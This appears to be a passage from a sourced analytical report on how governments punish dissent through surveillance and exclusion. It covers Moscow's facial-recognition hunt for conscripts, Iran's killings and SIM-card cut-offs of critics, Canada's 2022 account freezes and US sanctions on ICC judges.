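The pressure has since spread to men who have not ignored a summons. On 15 September 2026 the Federal Notary Chamber wrote to its regional branches about men aged 18 to 30 who are not in the reserve. Without military papers, these men may be unable to take out a mortgage, buy or sell property or register a business, according to The Moscow Times' Russian service, which cites The Sunday Times. The law allows such restrictions only after a man has missed a summons by 20 days. If notaries follow the letter as reported,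 they will refuse more people than the law requires, and men will have to prove that they are in good standing.

Notaries in Moscow and the Samara region had already begun refusing to certify powers of attorney for conscripts who wanted someone else to deal with the enlistment office. Without a representative, a man who wants to argue his case has to go in person to the office he is trying to avoid.

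Meduza's *Russian men of draft age could be denied passports for foreign travel* (2026) reports on Interior Ministry materials that list the lack of a military ID as a ground for rejecting a draft-age man's application for a foreign travel passport. TASS, which saw the materials in October, did not make clear whether they change the current procedure. Campaigners say applicants currently have to show a military ID only if they have one. In May 2023 the lower house approved a stricter rule for men already under a travel ban, who must surrender their passports or have them declared void, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Lawmakers Greenlight Expansions for Border Guards to Seize Passports* (2023).

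### Moscow's cameras

The register's bans have little effect on a man who rents informally, works for cash and never travels. The police have to find him, and in Moscow they can use facial recognition to do so.

Moscow began adding facial recognition to its street cameras in 2017 and extended it to the metro in 2018. By September 2020 all of the city's roughly 175,000 cameras had it, and by 2022 there were more than 220,000 cameras, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). The footage goes to a single data centre that the city's IT department runs, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russia*.

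Facial recognition software converts each face in a picture into a template, a set of measurements that it can compare with templates made from other photographs. The police can identify a stranger by searching databases for a match to their picture. They can also load a list of names to locate people. When a camera captures the face of someone on the list, the system alerts nearby officers, who stop the person and check their documents.

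Draft enforcement mainly uses the second method. In October 2022, during mobilisation, Human Rights Watch's *Russia Uses Facial Recognition to Hunt Down Draft Evaders* (2022) cited reports that police had detained at least seven men in a month after the cameras flagged them. Officials released some because they were not eligible, and told at least two to go to the front. In April 2023, Loktev confirmed that the city was using its cameras to work out where conscripts lived, and said employers were passing on information about their staff on the mayor's instructions.

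A young bank worker told AFP that he had avoided the metro for weeks because of the cameras. One Friday in late 2024, heavy traffic led him to take it to visit his mother. Two officers boarded his carriage at the next station, and within three days he was in a military unit. No one had to know his address to find him. Known detentions number in the dozens, against an annual draft of nearly 300,000, although many probably never reach a rights group. The cameras may therefore do more by frightening men than by catching them.

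According to The Christian Science Monitor's *‘The Digital Gulag’*, the authorities had already used the same cameras to fine people who broke covid lockdowns, and then to detain people who had joined the 2021 demonstrations for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, sometimes weeks afterwards. OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors political arrests, counted 219 delayed detentions in 39 regions in 2018 and found that the practice became widespread from 2020. Police took people from their workplaces, from university classes and in one case from a school lesson. The authorities have a year to bring the usual charge, so people who get home safely from a rally can still be charged months later.

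Police have also detained people before a protest started. On 12 June 2022, the Russia Day holiday, they used facial recognition to detain 43 people in the Moscow metro, out of at least 67 detained nationwide, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *OVD-Info* (2022). Officers told some of them that their names were on a "Russia Day bulletin". Police later released several without charge, which suggests that the aim was to keep them from protesting that day. A journalist had a similar experience because the metro's system matched him to a social media picture of him covering an anti-war protest, according to Biometric Update's *Russia uses its facial recognition system to show reporters who's the boss*.

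Small acts of protest can now bring a penalty too. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* describes a pensioner in Astrakhan who wrote "No to War" on buildings in red marker. The authorities identified him from surveillance footage and sentenced him to three years of restricted freedom.

Of the two systems, only the face matching relies on AI, which lets the police search for thousands of people at once in a crowd of millions. The register compares dates and sends messages. It needs linked databases, fixed rules and a commissar's signature, and could have worked before modern machine learning existed. It also covers the whole country, while a camera network as dense as Moscow's does not. The register would probably bring a ruler more conscripts, while the cameras would probably catch more protesters.

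Their errors also differ. In October 2020 the metro's software matched a passenger named Sergey Mezhuyev to somebody else's image, and police detained him by mistake. Better software would make such mismatches rarer. In 2022 the system correctly recognised Yulia Zhivtsova, an activist, but wrongly flagged her as a draftee. By her account, it matched her face to a photograph that police took after arresting her at an anti-war protest. Police let her go but charged her with "discrediting" the army over a "no to war" tattoo on her palm. As with the reservist in Krasnodar, the error was in her record, so more accurate recognition would only have made the system more likely to flag her.

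### Going to court

On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro, without being stopped, carrying a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing up to five years in prison for repeated peaceful protests. The police anti-extremism unit found pictures of the journey on a public Telegram channel. The pictures did not name him, but within two days officers had identified him and found his address. They collected metro footage, went to his home on 30 August while he was out, and arrested him an hour later at a station. He says they told him that the cameras had recognised him. A Moscow court fined him 20,000 roubles, then about €283, for failing to give notice of a solo demonstration using a "quickly (de)assembled object", the cardboard figure.

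Glukhin could not prove that the police had used facial recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record it. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that they had, because they had identified him quickly, there was no other explanation and the government did not deny it. On 4 July 2023 the court ruled unanimously that Russia had violated his rights to private life and to freedom of expression. It held that live facial recognition needs the highest level of justification, and that using it to find a peaceful demonstrator accused of a minor offence met no "pressing social need". It also had "strong doubts" about the quality of Russia's law, which let police process biometric data in connection with any judicial proceedings, however trivial, and set out no procedure for authorising or supervising the searches.

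According to Cocito (2024), the court in *Glukhin v. Russia* objected to police using facial recognition on protesters without detailed rules and safeguards. It did not find police facial recognition incompatible with human rights as such, so a government that wrote such rules might satisfy the court.

The judgment was also hard to enforce against Russia. The court awarded Glukhin €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs, but Russia had ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022 and had stopped corresponding with the court months earlier. The court could hear the case only because the events took place while Russia was still a party.

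Challenges inside Russia can make matters worse for the person who brings them. Oleg Filatchev, head of the rights group Civil Alliance of Russia, says that when a conscript contests his draft order in court, the enlistment office marks him as a draft dodger in government databases, and facial recognition cameras then identify him. The Moscow Times' *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Drafts* (2025) reports the case of one of his clients, aged 19. The group had filed a complaint outside the courts, was preparing a lawsuit and had strongly advised him to stay off the metro. Police detained him when he went to meet his girlfriend at Timiryazevskaya station, according to The Insider's *Facial recognition used in Moscow metro to detain military draft evaders*. When the group reached him by phone at the assembly point for conscripts, he said that about 20 other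 men there had been caught the same way.

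## Iran: killings, arrests and phone-line cut-offs

Iranians who criticise the government online can lose the phone number they need to access their bank account, and officials then tell them what they must do to get it back. In January 2026, Iranian security forces shot thousands of protesters dead. Because the government used both methods on the same population within months, Iran is a better case than most for studying whether states that can cut people off from services kill and jail fewer of them.

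### Headscarves, number plates and text messages

Iranian law requires women to cover their hair in public. In September 2022 Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old Kurdish woman, died in the custody of the morality police, who had arrested her over the way she wore her headscarf. Security forces killed at least 551 people in the protests that followed, according to *Situation of human rights in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), by Sato, the UN's independent expert on the country. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the government then installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women without a headscarf.

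Women in cars are probably the easiest to trace, because a number plate leads to a registered owner, and the owner has a phone. According to Iran International, a Persian-language outlet in Britain that opposes the government, police officers and vetted members of the public can report these women through a phone app called Nazer, entering the place, date and time. In September 2024 the authorities extended the app to ambulances, taxis and public transport (Al-Monitor, 2025). The car's owner may be the woman's husband or a taxi driver, so a penalty on the car can fall on someone who has broken no dress rule.

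The fullest account of the events in this section is the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026). Iran has never let the mission's investigators into the country, so they rely on interviews, documents and verified video. They found that women in Tehran, Gilan and Isfahan provinces were still receiving text messages warning them that they had broken the hijab laws. Officials impounded some women's cars, and officials and private individuals harassed women in public and beat some of them. The authorities also closed at least 50 cafes, restaurants and other businesses between June and October 2025 for serving women without a hijab, which gives every owner a reason to refuse them service.

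Police can't trace a woman on foot by number plate, so they need her face or an informer. At Amirkabir University in Tehran, the authorities put facial recognition software at the entrance gate, and they have flown drones over public places. Investigators believe that cameras on major roads are also used to look for women without headscarves, according to National Herald's *Iran using surveillance to target women violating headscarf law*. It is hard to say how well any of this works. Forbidden Stories, a network of investigative journalists, notes that for years no journalist managed to document the technology in detail. People still do much of the surveillance, and in October 2025 a Tehran official announced "volunteer squads" of 80,000 trained hijab enforcers.

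Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of how many women cover their hair, but most indirect signs suggest that compliance did not rise. Officials reported more than 97,500 public warnings over the New Year holiday in spring 2025. Iran has roughly 42 million women and girls. If one in ten went uncovered during the holiday, a figure chosen only for illustration, each had about a 2% chance of receiving a warning. The deterrence rule from the first section predicts little obedience at so low a risk unless the penalty is severe, and a text message is a mild penalty. In December 2025 the head of the judiciary was still ordering police, intelligence officers and prosecutors to confront women who refused the hijab, which he would hardly have needed to do if cameras had secured compliance. Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that the technology was failing to end the defiance even before the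 uprising of January 2026.

### The killings of January 2026

The protests began on 28 December 2025 over the collapsing economy and spread to all 31 provinces. President Masoud Pezeshkian called for dialogue. The Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, said on 3 January that protest was justified but that "rioters" should be "put in their place". By then, security forces had killed at least 28 protesters and bystanders in eight provinces, according to one human rights organisation.

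On the evening of 8 January the government cut off the internet, mobile networks and landlines, and the shooting became much worse soon afterwards. The UN mission says millions of people were on the streets, though Reuters' *Iran’s wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026) reports tens of thousands of protesters in January. On 9 January Iran's National Security Council reportedly told the security forces to end the protests "without any restraint". Witnesses in Tehran, Karaj and Fardis saw security forces fire shotguns, rifles and heavy machine guns into crowds. One source told the mission that surgeons at an Isfahan hospital had to remove the eyeballs of some 450 protesters.

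The commander of the police special forces said his men used no firearms against protesters, only "non-lethal means" such as water cannons and paintball guns. The government also blames terrorists and violent protesters for damage to mosques, banks, ambulances and homes. The mission found signs that some protesters had burned vehicles and vandalised a mosque in Tehran.

Estimates of the death toll differ more than tenfold. The middle estimate comes from HRANA, a news agency that Iranian human rights activists run from the United States. The highest comes from Iran International, and Kyunghyang Shinmun's *수백명 체포” 전쟁통에 탄압 강화하는 이란 정권···“1월8일보다 더 가혹한 타격* describes the basis for that estimate.

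| Who counted | Deaths | What the figure rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian government, late January | 3,117 | Its own records; it calls 690 of the dead terrorists or rioters and says that terrorists killed the others |
| HRANA, 15 February | 7,015 confirmed, with 11,744 more under review | Confirmed deaths, including at least 6,508 protesters and 214 members of the security forces |
| Iran International | More than 36,500 | Classified documents, field reports, and testimony from medical staff, witnesses and families |

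If HRANA confirmed every case under review, its total would be 18,759, about half of Iran International's. HRANA's confirmed count is the safest minimum, but it is probably far below the true number because the state worked hard to prevent counting. Sato received reports that hospitals had recorded gunshot wounds under other diagnoses and that security forces had confiscated patient files. Families had to pay the equivalent of $5,000 to $7,000 to recover a body, and officials seem to have used the fee to make them sign papers saying that the dead person had belonged to the Basij, a pro-government militia. Iran International's figure could be right, but outsiders cannot check the classified documents behind it.

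Mass arrests followed. State-affiliated media reported thousands, and one human rights organisation estimated more than 50,000 by mid-February. The judiciary said on 17 February that it had referred 10,538 people for prosecution. The authorities found people partly through ordinary records and physical searches. Officers stopped people in the street to look through their phones for protest material, raided hospital wards and took lists of admitted patients. An Interior Ministry official also ordered university hospitals to hand over information on the injured, supposedly so that the state could compensate them. Many wounded protesters stayed away from hospitals, and one medical worker described treating badly infected pellet wounds days later.

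### Why the cameras did not decide it

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that extreme violence saved the regime, not its technology. The cameras could neither make women cover their hair nor keep crowds at home. Live ammunition and, by their account, foreign Shia militias ended the uprising. Foreign fighters have fewer ties to the crowd, so a government that can call on them depends less on its own soldiers' consent. In Madagascar, a unit that refused to shoot its fellow citizens helped bring down a president.

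Some arithmetic supports their argument. If two million people took part and security forces killed 6,508 of them, each protester had about a one in 300 chance of being killed. With 36,500 deaths, the chance would be one in 55. If only 100,000 people took part, even the lower toll would mean one in 15. Even a one in 300 chance can deter people when the punishment is death. Suppose a person gains 5 from protesting, as in the earlier example, and would count losing a phone line as a loss of 50 and being killed as a loss of 10,000. At a risk of one in 300, the expected loss is about 0.2 for the phone line and 33 for death, so only the threat of death keeps the person at home. A government that cannot identify most of a crowd therefore needs very severe punishment to deter protest.

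The killings could not frighten people who had not heard of them, and the UN mission notes that the blackout left Iranians unaware of what was happening elsewhere. The Independent's *Iran in paralysis as internet blackout freezes banks and daily life* reports that large crowds were out again on 9 January. The shooting probably cleared the streets first, and fear spread as survivors talked and phone service returned. On 17 January Khamenei acknowledged that "thousands of people" had died.

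Technology may also have done more than Anastasopoulos and Lian allow. Gulf News' *Drones, automation and speed*, drawing on CNN, describes a coordinated campaign in which surveillance drones, blackouts and psychological operations accompanied the lethal force. The blackout made it harder for protesters to coordinate and for the world to see the killing. Film of the 1991 massacre in Dili turned opinion against Indonesia, and Iran's rulers had reason to limit such footage. The Independent's *As protests rage, Iran pulls the plug on contact with the world* reports that people still sent out videos through Starlink, a satellite internet service that is illegal in Iran, although someone, probably the government, seemed to be jamming it. Controlling communications probably helped the government survive, but cutting them off doesn't require AI, and these accounts don't show that facial recognition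 decided the outcome.

The Revolutionary Guards, the military force whose job is to protect the regime, seem to agree that the crackdown of 8 January frightened people. In March 2026, while the United States and Israel were bombing Iran, the Guards' intelligence arm warned that anyone who protested in the streets would suffer a far harsher blow than on 8 January. Mint's *Iran unleashes new crackdown on its people to head off uprising* reported that armed men in plain clothes patrolled on motorcycles and searched cars at checkpoints, and it found no open challenge to the government at home.

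### What a phone number opens

Every Iranian SIM card is registered to a person, so banks, courts, insurers and government offices use the phone number as proof of identity. To transfer money, a customer enters the details on a bank's website or app, then types in a one-time password that the bank texts to the registered number. If the line is disconnected, the password never arrives and the transfer fails. Universities, online shops and food-delivery apps also rely on texted passwords, according to *O Irã sem sinal* (2026), an opinion column in the Brazilian outlet Último Segundo. An official can therefore cut one person off from these services by disconnecting one number.

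Some people learn that their phone line has been cut off only when they need it. Sina, a 25-year-old, was trying to book a taxi home from university. Zia Nabavi, a former political prisoner, was at a doctor's office and needed his banking messages. Reyhaneh Saeedi, a physician and activist, said that losing her line for months had in effect stopped her from practising, because she could not issue prescriptions or renew her licences. Mina, a 63-year-old in Isfahan, lost access to Sana, the judiciary's electronic system, and so could not find out whether she had been charged with a crime. ABP Live's *Iran Blocks SIM Cards Of Critics, Cutting Access To Banking, Government Services* describes all four cases, drawing on reporting by the German broadcaster DW.

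The authorities were already cutting off phone lines before the uprising. In September 2024 they deactivated the SIM cards of journalists, activists and human rights defenders, then summoned them for interrogation, according to earlier UN mission findings quoted in Religion Unplugged's *Iran Ramps Up Efforts To Target Women And Girls By Using Technology*. More cut-offs followed the twelve-day war with Israel in June 2025 and the protests of January 2026. The authorities have apparently also cut off phone lines to enforce the hijab. An Último Segundo column says, without giving a source, that Mahsa Safaei, a car mechanic who posted videos of herself at work in short sleeves with her head uncovered, could not have a phone line for three years.

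### From a dead line to a pledge

The UN mission found that officials had deactivated victims' SIM cards without a court order or formal charge, often without warning, and had left the victims no way to challenge the decision. The actress Shaghayegh Dehghan said she did not know which institution was behind her disconnection.

People whose lines have been cut off are then summoned. After Sina went to a telecommunications centre to ask about his line, a man who said he was from the Revolutionary Guards' intelligence organisation rang and told him where to go to have it reconnected. Interrogators questioned him for about six hours and took his phone. Others have received instructions through Eitaa, an Iranian messaging app, or have had to report to the cyber division of the prosecutor's office. Sorour, a 41-year-old translator in Tehran, was questioned for hours about her posts on Instagram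 and X.

Officials then set their conditions. They told Sorour to make her account private and promise to stop supporting political prisoners and protesters. Sina had to sign a statement of "remorse" and publish posts in favour of the Islamic Republic. RFE/RL's *Speak Out, Lose Service* reports that Ali Akbar Gorji, a professor of constitutional law, lost his line after commenting on Iran's tensions with Israel, and that officials told him to delete critical posts and publish up to 20 supportive ones. RFE/RL is a broadcaster funded by the US government.

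By May 2026 the conditions for regaining access had grown. *Iranians told to post pro-government content to regain internet access* (Heidarkhani, 2026), published by Iran International, describes unsigned notices that demanded home and work addresses, pictures of bank cards, links to every social media account and a handwritten pledge. Some recipients had to find a guarantor who would answer for their future conduct. Some had to photograph themselves at government rallies carrying a flag or a picture of Khamenei. Those who had to publish 20 posts were told to spread them over several days "to make the activity appear natural".

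That last instruction suggests officials wanted other people to believe the posts. A forced post turns a visible critic into an apparent supporter. If people protest only when enough others seem willing, one such post could keep several of them at home.

The last step is reconnection, which does not always happen. A month after his interrogation, Sina still had neither his SIM card nor his phone. Saeedi had been disconnected for a second time. Mina refused to answer the summons, and the authorities blocked her national identity card as well. Debtors on China's court blacklist know that paying usually gets them off it, but Iranians who sign the pledge have no such rule. If enough people learn that signing may not restore their line, fewer will have a reason to sign.

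### A few voices, most of them anonymous

The evidence for these steps is thin. DW interviewed three people, all under false names, and added public statements by three named Iranians. RFE/RL names three people, including Gorji, and also relies on one academic and several journalists and activists without naming them. Heidarkhani relies on an unstated number of messages that Iranians sent to Iran International. None of these sources estimates how many people have lost their lines. The accounts also call for caution because of Iran International's politics, and because people whose lines came back quickly probably said nothing to foreign reporters.

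Still, the accounts share details that people are unlikely to have invented separately. The demand for 20 posts appears in both RFE/RL's account of 2025 and the notices of 2026. The UN mission, which makes findings only where it sees "reasonable grounds to believe" them, independently describes lost banking, deleted posts and forced praise of the government. It seems safe to say that the practice exists and follows a pattern. Ghazi, in *Iranians Say SIM Card Cutoffs Have Become A Tool To Punish Critics*, calls it one of the authorities' more effective tools, which may be true, but nobody has followed up enough people to show how many stopped criticising the government.

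The claim that AI picks out the targets has even less support, because it comes from the authorities. A text message quoted by RFE/RL attributed the detection of "hostile and biased activities" to "artificial intelligence", and the notices of May 2026 mentioned "smart surveillance and artificial intelligence systems". This is technically plausible, since language models can read posts cheaply and Sato cites reports that intelligence agencies have harvested follower lists and account activity in bulk. Mina had only left a comment under a foreign news outlet's post, and software makes it practical to search for such comments. A clerk could also have found it, however, and finding a law professor's public posts takes no special skill.

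The notices also give reason to doubt the claim, because officials would not need to ask for people's accounts, homes and employers if a system had already connected this information, unless they were testing people's honesty. The claim is useful to the state even if it is false, because people who believe that software reads everything will delete more than officials would have found.

### Fear nine months later

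Testimony about the effect of violence is much broader. For an October 2026 report, Reuters interviewed more than 75 people, including human rights experts, lawyers and ordinary Iranians. Many Iranians said that people who might otherwise protest were too frightened to do so. Interviewees described the fiercest repression in decades. State media broadcast news of executions, as well as confessions and re-enactments of alleged crimes. Security forces dragged a 15-year-old boy out of bed, and he next appeared in a blurred video, blindfolded and confessing.

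In September 2026 the authorities were executing protesters and political dissidents every week, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). In November the judiciary announced that it had executed three men over the January protests in Karaj. *Iran Executes Protest Detainees as Death Sentences Mount* (Rad, 2026) cites a rights group as saying that courts have sentenced at least 121 people to death over those protests.

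Interviews show that Iranians are afraid, but not how much each cause contributes. Since January they have lived through a massacre, a war, checkpoints, mass arrests and executions, any of which might keep them at home. People also know more about the executions than about the phone cut-offs, because the state publicizes executions to millions of viewers but cuts off critics' lines in private. If the cut-offs frighten the wider public at all, they probably do so by word of mouth.

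### Did cutting people off replace violence?

In Iran, the phone-line cut-offs added to state violence rather than replacing it. The police announced 21,000 arrests of "suspects" during and after the war of June 2025, and far more people were jailed after January 2026. Recorded executions rose from 975 in 2024 to 1,639 in 2025. That rise is weaker evidence of political repression than it seems, because about 95% of those executed in 2025 had been convicted of drug offences or murder, but the protest cases of 2026 also suggest that violence did not fall as the cut-offs spread.

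Exclusion also relies on violence at each step of the reported sequence. Sina went to an interrogation because he wanted his line back, so the Guards did not have to bring him in. His pledge mattered because the men who took it could jail him for breaking it. The notices threatened "heavier punishment" for repeat offenders, and Iranians reading them in May 2026 had recently heard the prosecutor general accuse all protesters of "enmity against God", a capital crime. In a country where a court could stop the interrogators, the same message would be only an illegal condition on phone service.

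Phone-line cut-offs also save less labour than the database comparison in the first section suggested. Disconnecting a number takes minutes, but if two officers questioned Sina for the full six hours, they spent 12 officer-hours on him, as much as the illustrative arrest required. Only the later method, in which people send in their own pledges and evidence of their posts, takes almost as little labour as punishment by database.

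In individual cases, the authorities may still have cut off critics' phones instead of jailing them, since jailing a well-known professor or actress attracts more attention. Officials seem to have used disconnection mostly against people who wrote criticism, and gunfire against people who gathered. But the UN mission also holds court documents showing that Revolutionary Courts, which try security cases, convicted social media users for criticising the government. Similar posts could therefore lead to disconnection for one person and prison for another.

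Iranian police cannot arrest people abroad, so the state relies more on economic pressure there. The judiciary said in April 2026 that the state had seized the assets of more than 400 journalists and artists abroad (ABC News, 2026). The state can still threaten to arrest their relatives in Iran. Zahra, a 23-year-old student living in Turkey, told Reuters that intelligence officers had threatened to arrest her mother in Iran over her Instagram posts.

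### The price of switching everyone off

Iran has also cut off everyone at once, for about 20 days in January and again for about 88 days from 28 February, when the war began. The second shutdown was the longest nationwide one in the country's history, according to VOA's *Mobile internet tariffs in Iran rise by 40%*. Together, the two covered nearly three quarters of the days between New Year and late May.

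In the first days of January's blackout, people could not use cash machines, bank services or card payments. Many shops closed, and government offices barely functioned. Sato reports that small and medium-sized businesses that sell online lost up to 80 or 90% of their revenue, and that the disruption affected millions of workers. An Iranian news report that she cites put the loss to the economy at 5 trillion tomans a day, about $35 million at the market rate then. That is about $700 million over 20 days, in a country where economic misery had started the protests. The figure probably leaves out many losses that are harder to measure, such as foreign customers who never came back.

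A blackout also makes the more selective tool, cutting off individual phone lines, ineffective. Officials cannot threaten to cut someone off from their bank's text messages when nobody is receiving them, and they cannot read posts that nobody can publish. The government had built a domestic network to avoid this problem, which was meant to keep Iranian banks and shops running while the outside world is unreachable. In January even that network failed in some areas.

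Since then the authorities have been moving towards a permanent system that gives some people more internet access than others. Sato describes officials blocking the global internet by default and opening selected services, while some institutions give fuller access only to people who register or pass a security check. Officials no longer have to find a critic and disconnect her, because she has to ask for access and they can ignore her request. A bill that returned to parliament in November 2025 would give the Supreme National Security Council control over internet access and make it a crime to use tools that get around the blocks.

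## Frozen accounts: Canada's protesters and the International Criminal Court's judges

Iranian officials cut critics off from their banks through the phone company. In February 2022 Canada's government, without going to court, had banks freeze the accounts of protesters who were blocking the centre of Ottawa. Since February 2025 the United States has imposed sanctions on judges and prosecutors of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, and some of them have lost bank accounts, credit cards and email. Neither Canada nor the United States needed AI to find its targets, because Canadian police could see whose lorries were in the street and the ICC publishes its judges' names. Both governments relied on banks and technology companies that had no dispute of their own with the people they cut off.

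### Nine days of emergency powers

The Ottawa protest began as a convoy of lorry drivers who opposed a new rule requiring them to be vaccinated against covid to enter Canada. They reached the capital on 28 January 2022 with hundreds of vehicles, and the organisers said they would stay until the authorities dropped every covid mandate. Horns and exhaust fumes made life miserable for people living nearby. Other groups blocked border crossings, including Canada's busiest, the Ambassador Bridge in Windsor. At the crossing in Coutts, Alberta, police seized 14 guns and arrested eleven people, four of whom faced charges of conspiracy to commit murder. These details come from the Federal Court of Appeal's judgment (2026) on whether the government had broken the law.

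On 14 February Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's government declared a public order emergency, the first under a 1988 law. Regulations issued the next day banned public assemblies likely to breach the peace, for example by seriously disrupting trade. They also banned travelling to such an assembly or giving money or goods to support one.

A separate Economic Order required banks, credit unions, insurers and crowdfunding sites to stop serving "designated persons", meaning anyone involved in these activities, even indirectly. The companies had to check continually for such customers and report their accounts and any related transactions to the federal police (the RCMP) or the intelligence service. No judge had to approve a freeze, and the order gave customers no way to challenge one.

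### How names reached the banks

The RCMP got names from local and provincial police, who passed on suspects from their criminal investigations, and from officers who identified vehicles in downtown Ottawa. According to the RCMP's *Statement on the freezing of financial accounts* (2022), the list covered "influencers" in the protest and vehicle owners or drivers who would not leave. The RCMP said it never gave banks a list of donors.

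The banks also had to look for designated persons themselves, without being told how. When they asked the RCMP, it advised them to "leverage the news" and use what they could find online. The appeal judges called this "troubling in the extreme". Isabelle Jacques of the Finance Department told a parliamentary committee that most freezes followed names from the RCMP and only some institutions acted on their own checks (Special Joint Committee on the Declaration of Emergency's *Evidence* (2022)). The bankers' association said its members had wanted to keep the measure away from ordinary customers. It reported that the six largest banks froze 180 accounts among more than 60 million customers (openparliament.ca).

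Jacques put the total at about 280 financial products, including credit cards and lines of credit, worth about C$8 million. One payment company held C$3.8 million of that, which leaves an average of about C$15,000 for each of the others. The appeal court gives about 257 accounts, and Canadian Underwriter's *No one's auto insurance was suspended under the Emergencies Act* gives the public inquiry's estimate of about 290. The totals probably differ because officials counted different products at different times. All of them are higher than the number of people affected, since the RCMP gave the banks only about 57 names of individuals and organisations, or one for every four or five accounts.

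Relatives who shared an account with a protester could also lose access, because the order made no exception for joint accounts. The government argued that an exception would have let protesters get at their money through the other account holder.

Banks began unfreezing accounts on 21 February, after the RCMP told them it no longer believed the people on its list were taking part. The government ended the emergency on 23 February, and the last frozen account was open again by the following day, so no account could have been frozen under the order for much more than a week.

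### Whether the freeze ended the blockades

Most of the border blockades ended too early for the freeze to have been the cause. Police had cleared the Ambassador Bridge by 13 February, and two other Ontario crossings had reopened by the 14th, the day before the Economic Order took effect. The remaining crossings, in Alberta, British Columbia and Manitoba, reopened on the 15th and 16th.

Ottawa is a better test of whether the freezes deterred protesters. About 500 lorries and other vehicles stood downtown on 14 February. The appeal court records that the protest lost momentum once the freezes had begun, but between 17 and 21 February police also arrested 196 people, more than three times as many as they had named to the banks. They removed 115 vehicles in the same operation, so up to about 385 left without being towed. Some of those drivers may have gone home to protect their savings, and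 others because they saw the police coming. The government told the court that the order had deterred people, but it is hard to separate fear of a frozen account from fear of arrest because both threats arrived in the same week.

Jacques said the order had two aims, to cut off money for illegal activity and to dissuade people from taking part. It required crowdfunding sites and payment companies holding protesters' money to register with FINTRAC, the agency that monitors money laundering. This did little to cut off the money, because registration normally takes about 30 days and the emergency ended before any company had completed it. Barry MacKillop, a deputy director of FINTRAC, told the committee that the agency had received no reports of anyone funding insurrection.

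### An inquiry and two courts

Canadian law requires a public inquiry after any such emergency. Its commissioner, the judge Paul Rouleau, reported in February 2023 that the government had met the legal threshold, but that better policing and more involvement from every level of government could have made the emergency unnecessary (CTV News' *9 things you might have missed in the Emergencies Act inquiry report*).

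In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that declaring the emergency had been unreasonable. He also found breaches of freedom of expression and of the right against unreasonable search and seizure, but he rejected claims based on peaceful assembly, association and personal liberty (JURIST (2024)). The Federal Court of Appeal upheld his ruling on 16 January 2026. Some of the evidence against the government came from its own security services. The intelligence service never assessed the protests as a threat to national security, and the head of the RCMP had written just before the declaration that police had not yet used all the tools available to them.

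The appeal judges found that the order breached Canada's constitutional protection against seizure by making banks give the police, without a warrant, financial information that the police could have used to prosecute the banks' customers. Blocking people's money without reading their records did not breach the protection, because it covers privacy and not property. The judges suggested ways to repair such an order, including a bar on using the information in prosecutions, a higher standard of suspicion and a way for customers to seek a review.

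A future government could therefore freeze accounts again under a better-drafted order if it faced a real emergency. Saskatchewan's government argued that freezing money without minimal procedural protections denies people due process. The judges declined to decide this, because Saskatchewan was only an intervener in the case and the two protesters whose accounts had been frozen had not raised the point.

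The government argues that its measures were targeted, proportionate and limited in time (CityNews' *Feds appealing use of Emergencies Act during 'Freedom Convoy' at Supreme Court* (2026)). It also says that people stopped being "designated" when they left the blockade. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association, which brought one of the challenges, does not support the convoy and accepts that police had to clear the blockades. It argues that governments must obey the law even in a crisis (Radio-Canada's *La Cour suprême se penchera sur la Loi sur les mesures d’urgence* (2026)). The evidence about police powers seems to favour the association's position, but the disorder was serious and Ottawa's police chief had said publicly that there might be no policing solution.

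On 22 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the government's appeal, along with cross-appeals from two civil liberties groups. Filings are due through May 2027, and the court had not set a hearing date when it published the schedule (Supreme Court of Canada's *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026)), so its ruling will come more than five years after the accounts reopened.

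### Washington's order against the ICC

The ICC tries individuals for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. It has 125 member states, but the United States and Israel have never joined. In November 2024 its judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over the war in Gaza.

On 6 February 2025 President Donald Trump declared a national emergency over the ICC's attempts to prosecute Americans, or citizens of allied countries that have not accepted its jurisdiction. His order lets officials place people on the Treasury's sanctions list. The government then freezes those people's assets in the United States and bars Americans and American companies from giving them money, goods or services.

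The first person listed was Karim Khan, the ICC's chief prosecutor. Four judges followed in June 2025, then more judges, two deputy prosecutors and several Palestinian human rights groups. By spring 2026 the list included eleven ICC officials, eight of them judges. In August the ICC's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer, Abdoulaye Seye, were added (EEAS's *International Criminal Court* (2026)). By early October the State Department counted 17 people sanctioned under the order, including some who were not ICC staff (National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself*).

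Secretary of State Marco Rubio says the ICC is politicised and infringes the sovereignty of non-member countries when it prosecutes their citizens (AP's *US slams ICC judges with sanctions over investigation into Israel* (2025)). Many American politicians of both parties share his objection to the ICC's jurisdiction. That objection explains why Washington refuses to cooperate with the ICC, but the sanctions go further by penalising individual judges for their rulings.

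### What the law required and what companies added

Three of the judges described their losses in a lawsuit they filed in New York in June 2026 (JNS's *International Criminal Court judges sue Trump admin in NY court over sanctions*). Kimberly Prost, a Canadian, has to pay in cash when she travels outside the European Union or Canada. Amazon, Google and Expedia have limited or closed her accounts, which makes it hard to book a hotel. She had said earlier that Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, stopped responding to her (MLex). Solomy Balungi Bossa, from Uganda, lost her personal Google email. Reine Alapini-Gansou, from Benin, can no longer use a credit card from a French bank and no longer walks to work because she fears an attack.

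A fourth judge, Beti Hohler of Slovenia, told the German newspaper *Die Zeit* that a European bank where she had been a customer for decades closed her account immediately. Her credit cards stopped working within 24 hours (osna.fm's *ICC Judge Calls for European Resistance Against US Sanctions Backlash*).

US law required American companies to stop serving the judges, with some exceptions, but European banks had no such duty under it unless a transaction involved the United States.

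| What the person or court lost | Who withdrew it | What US law required |
|---|---|---|
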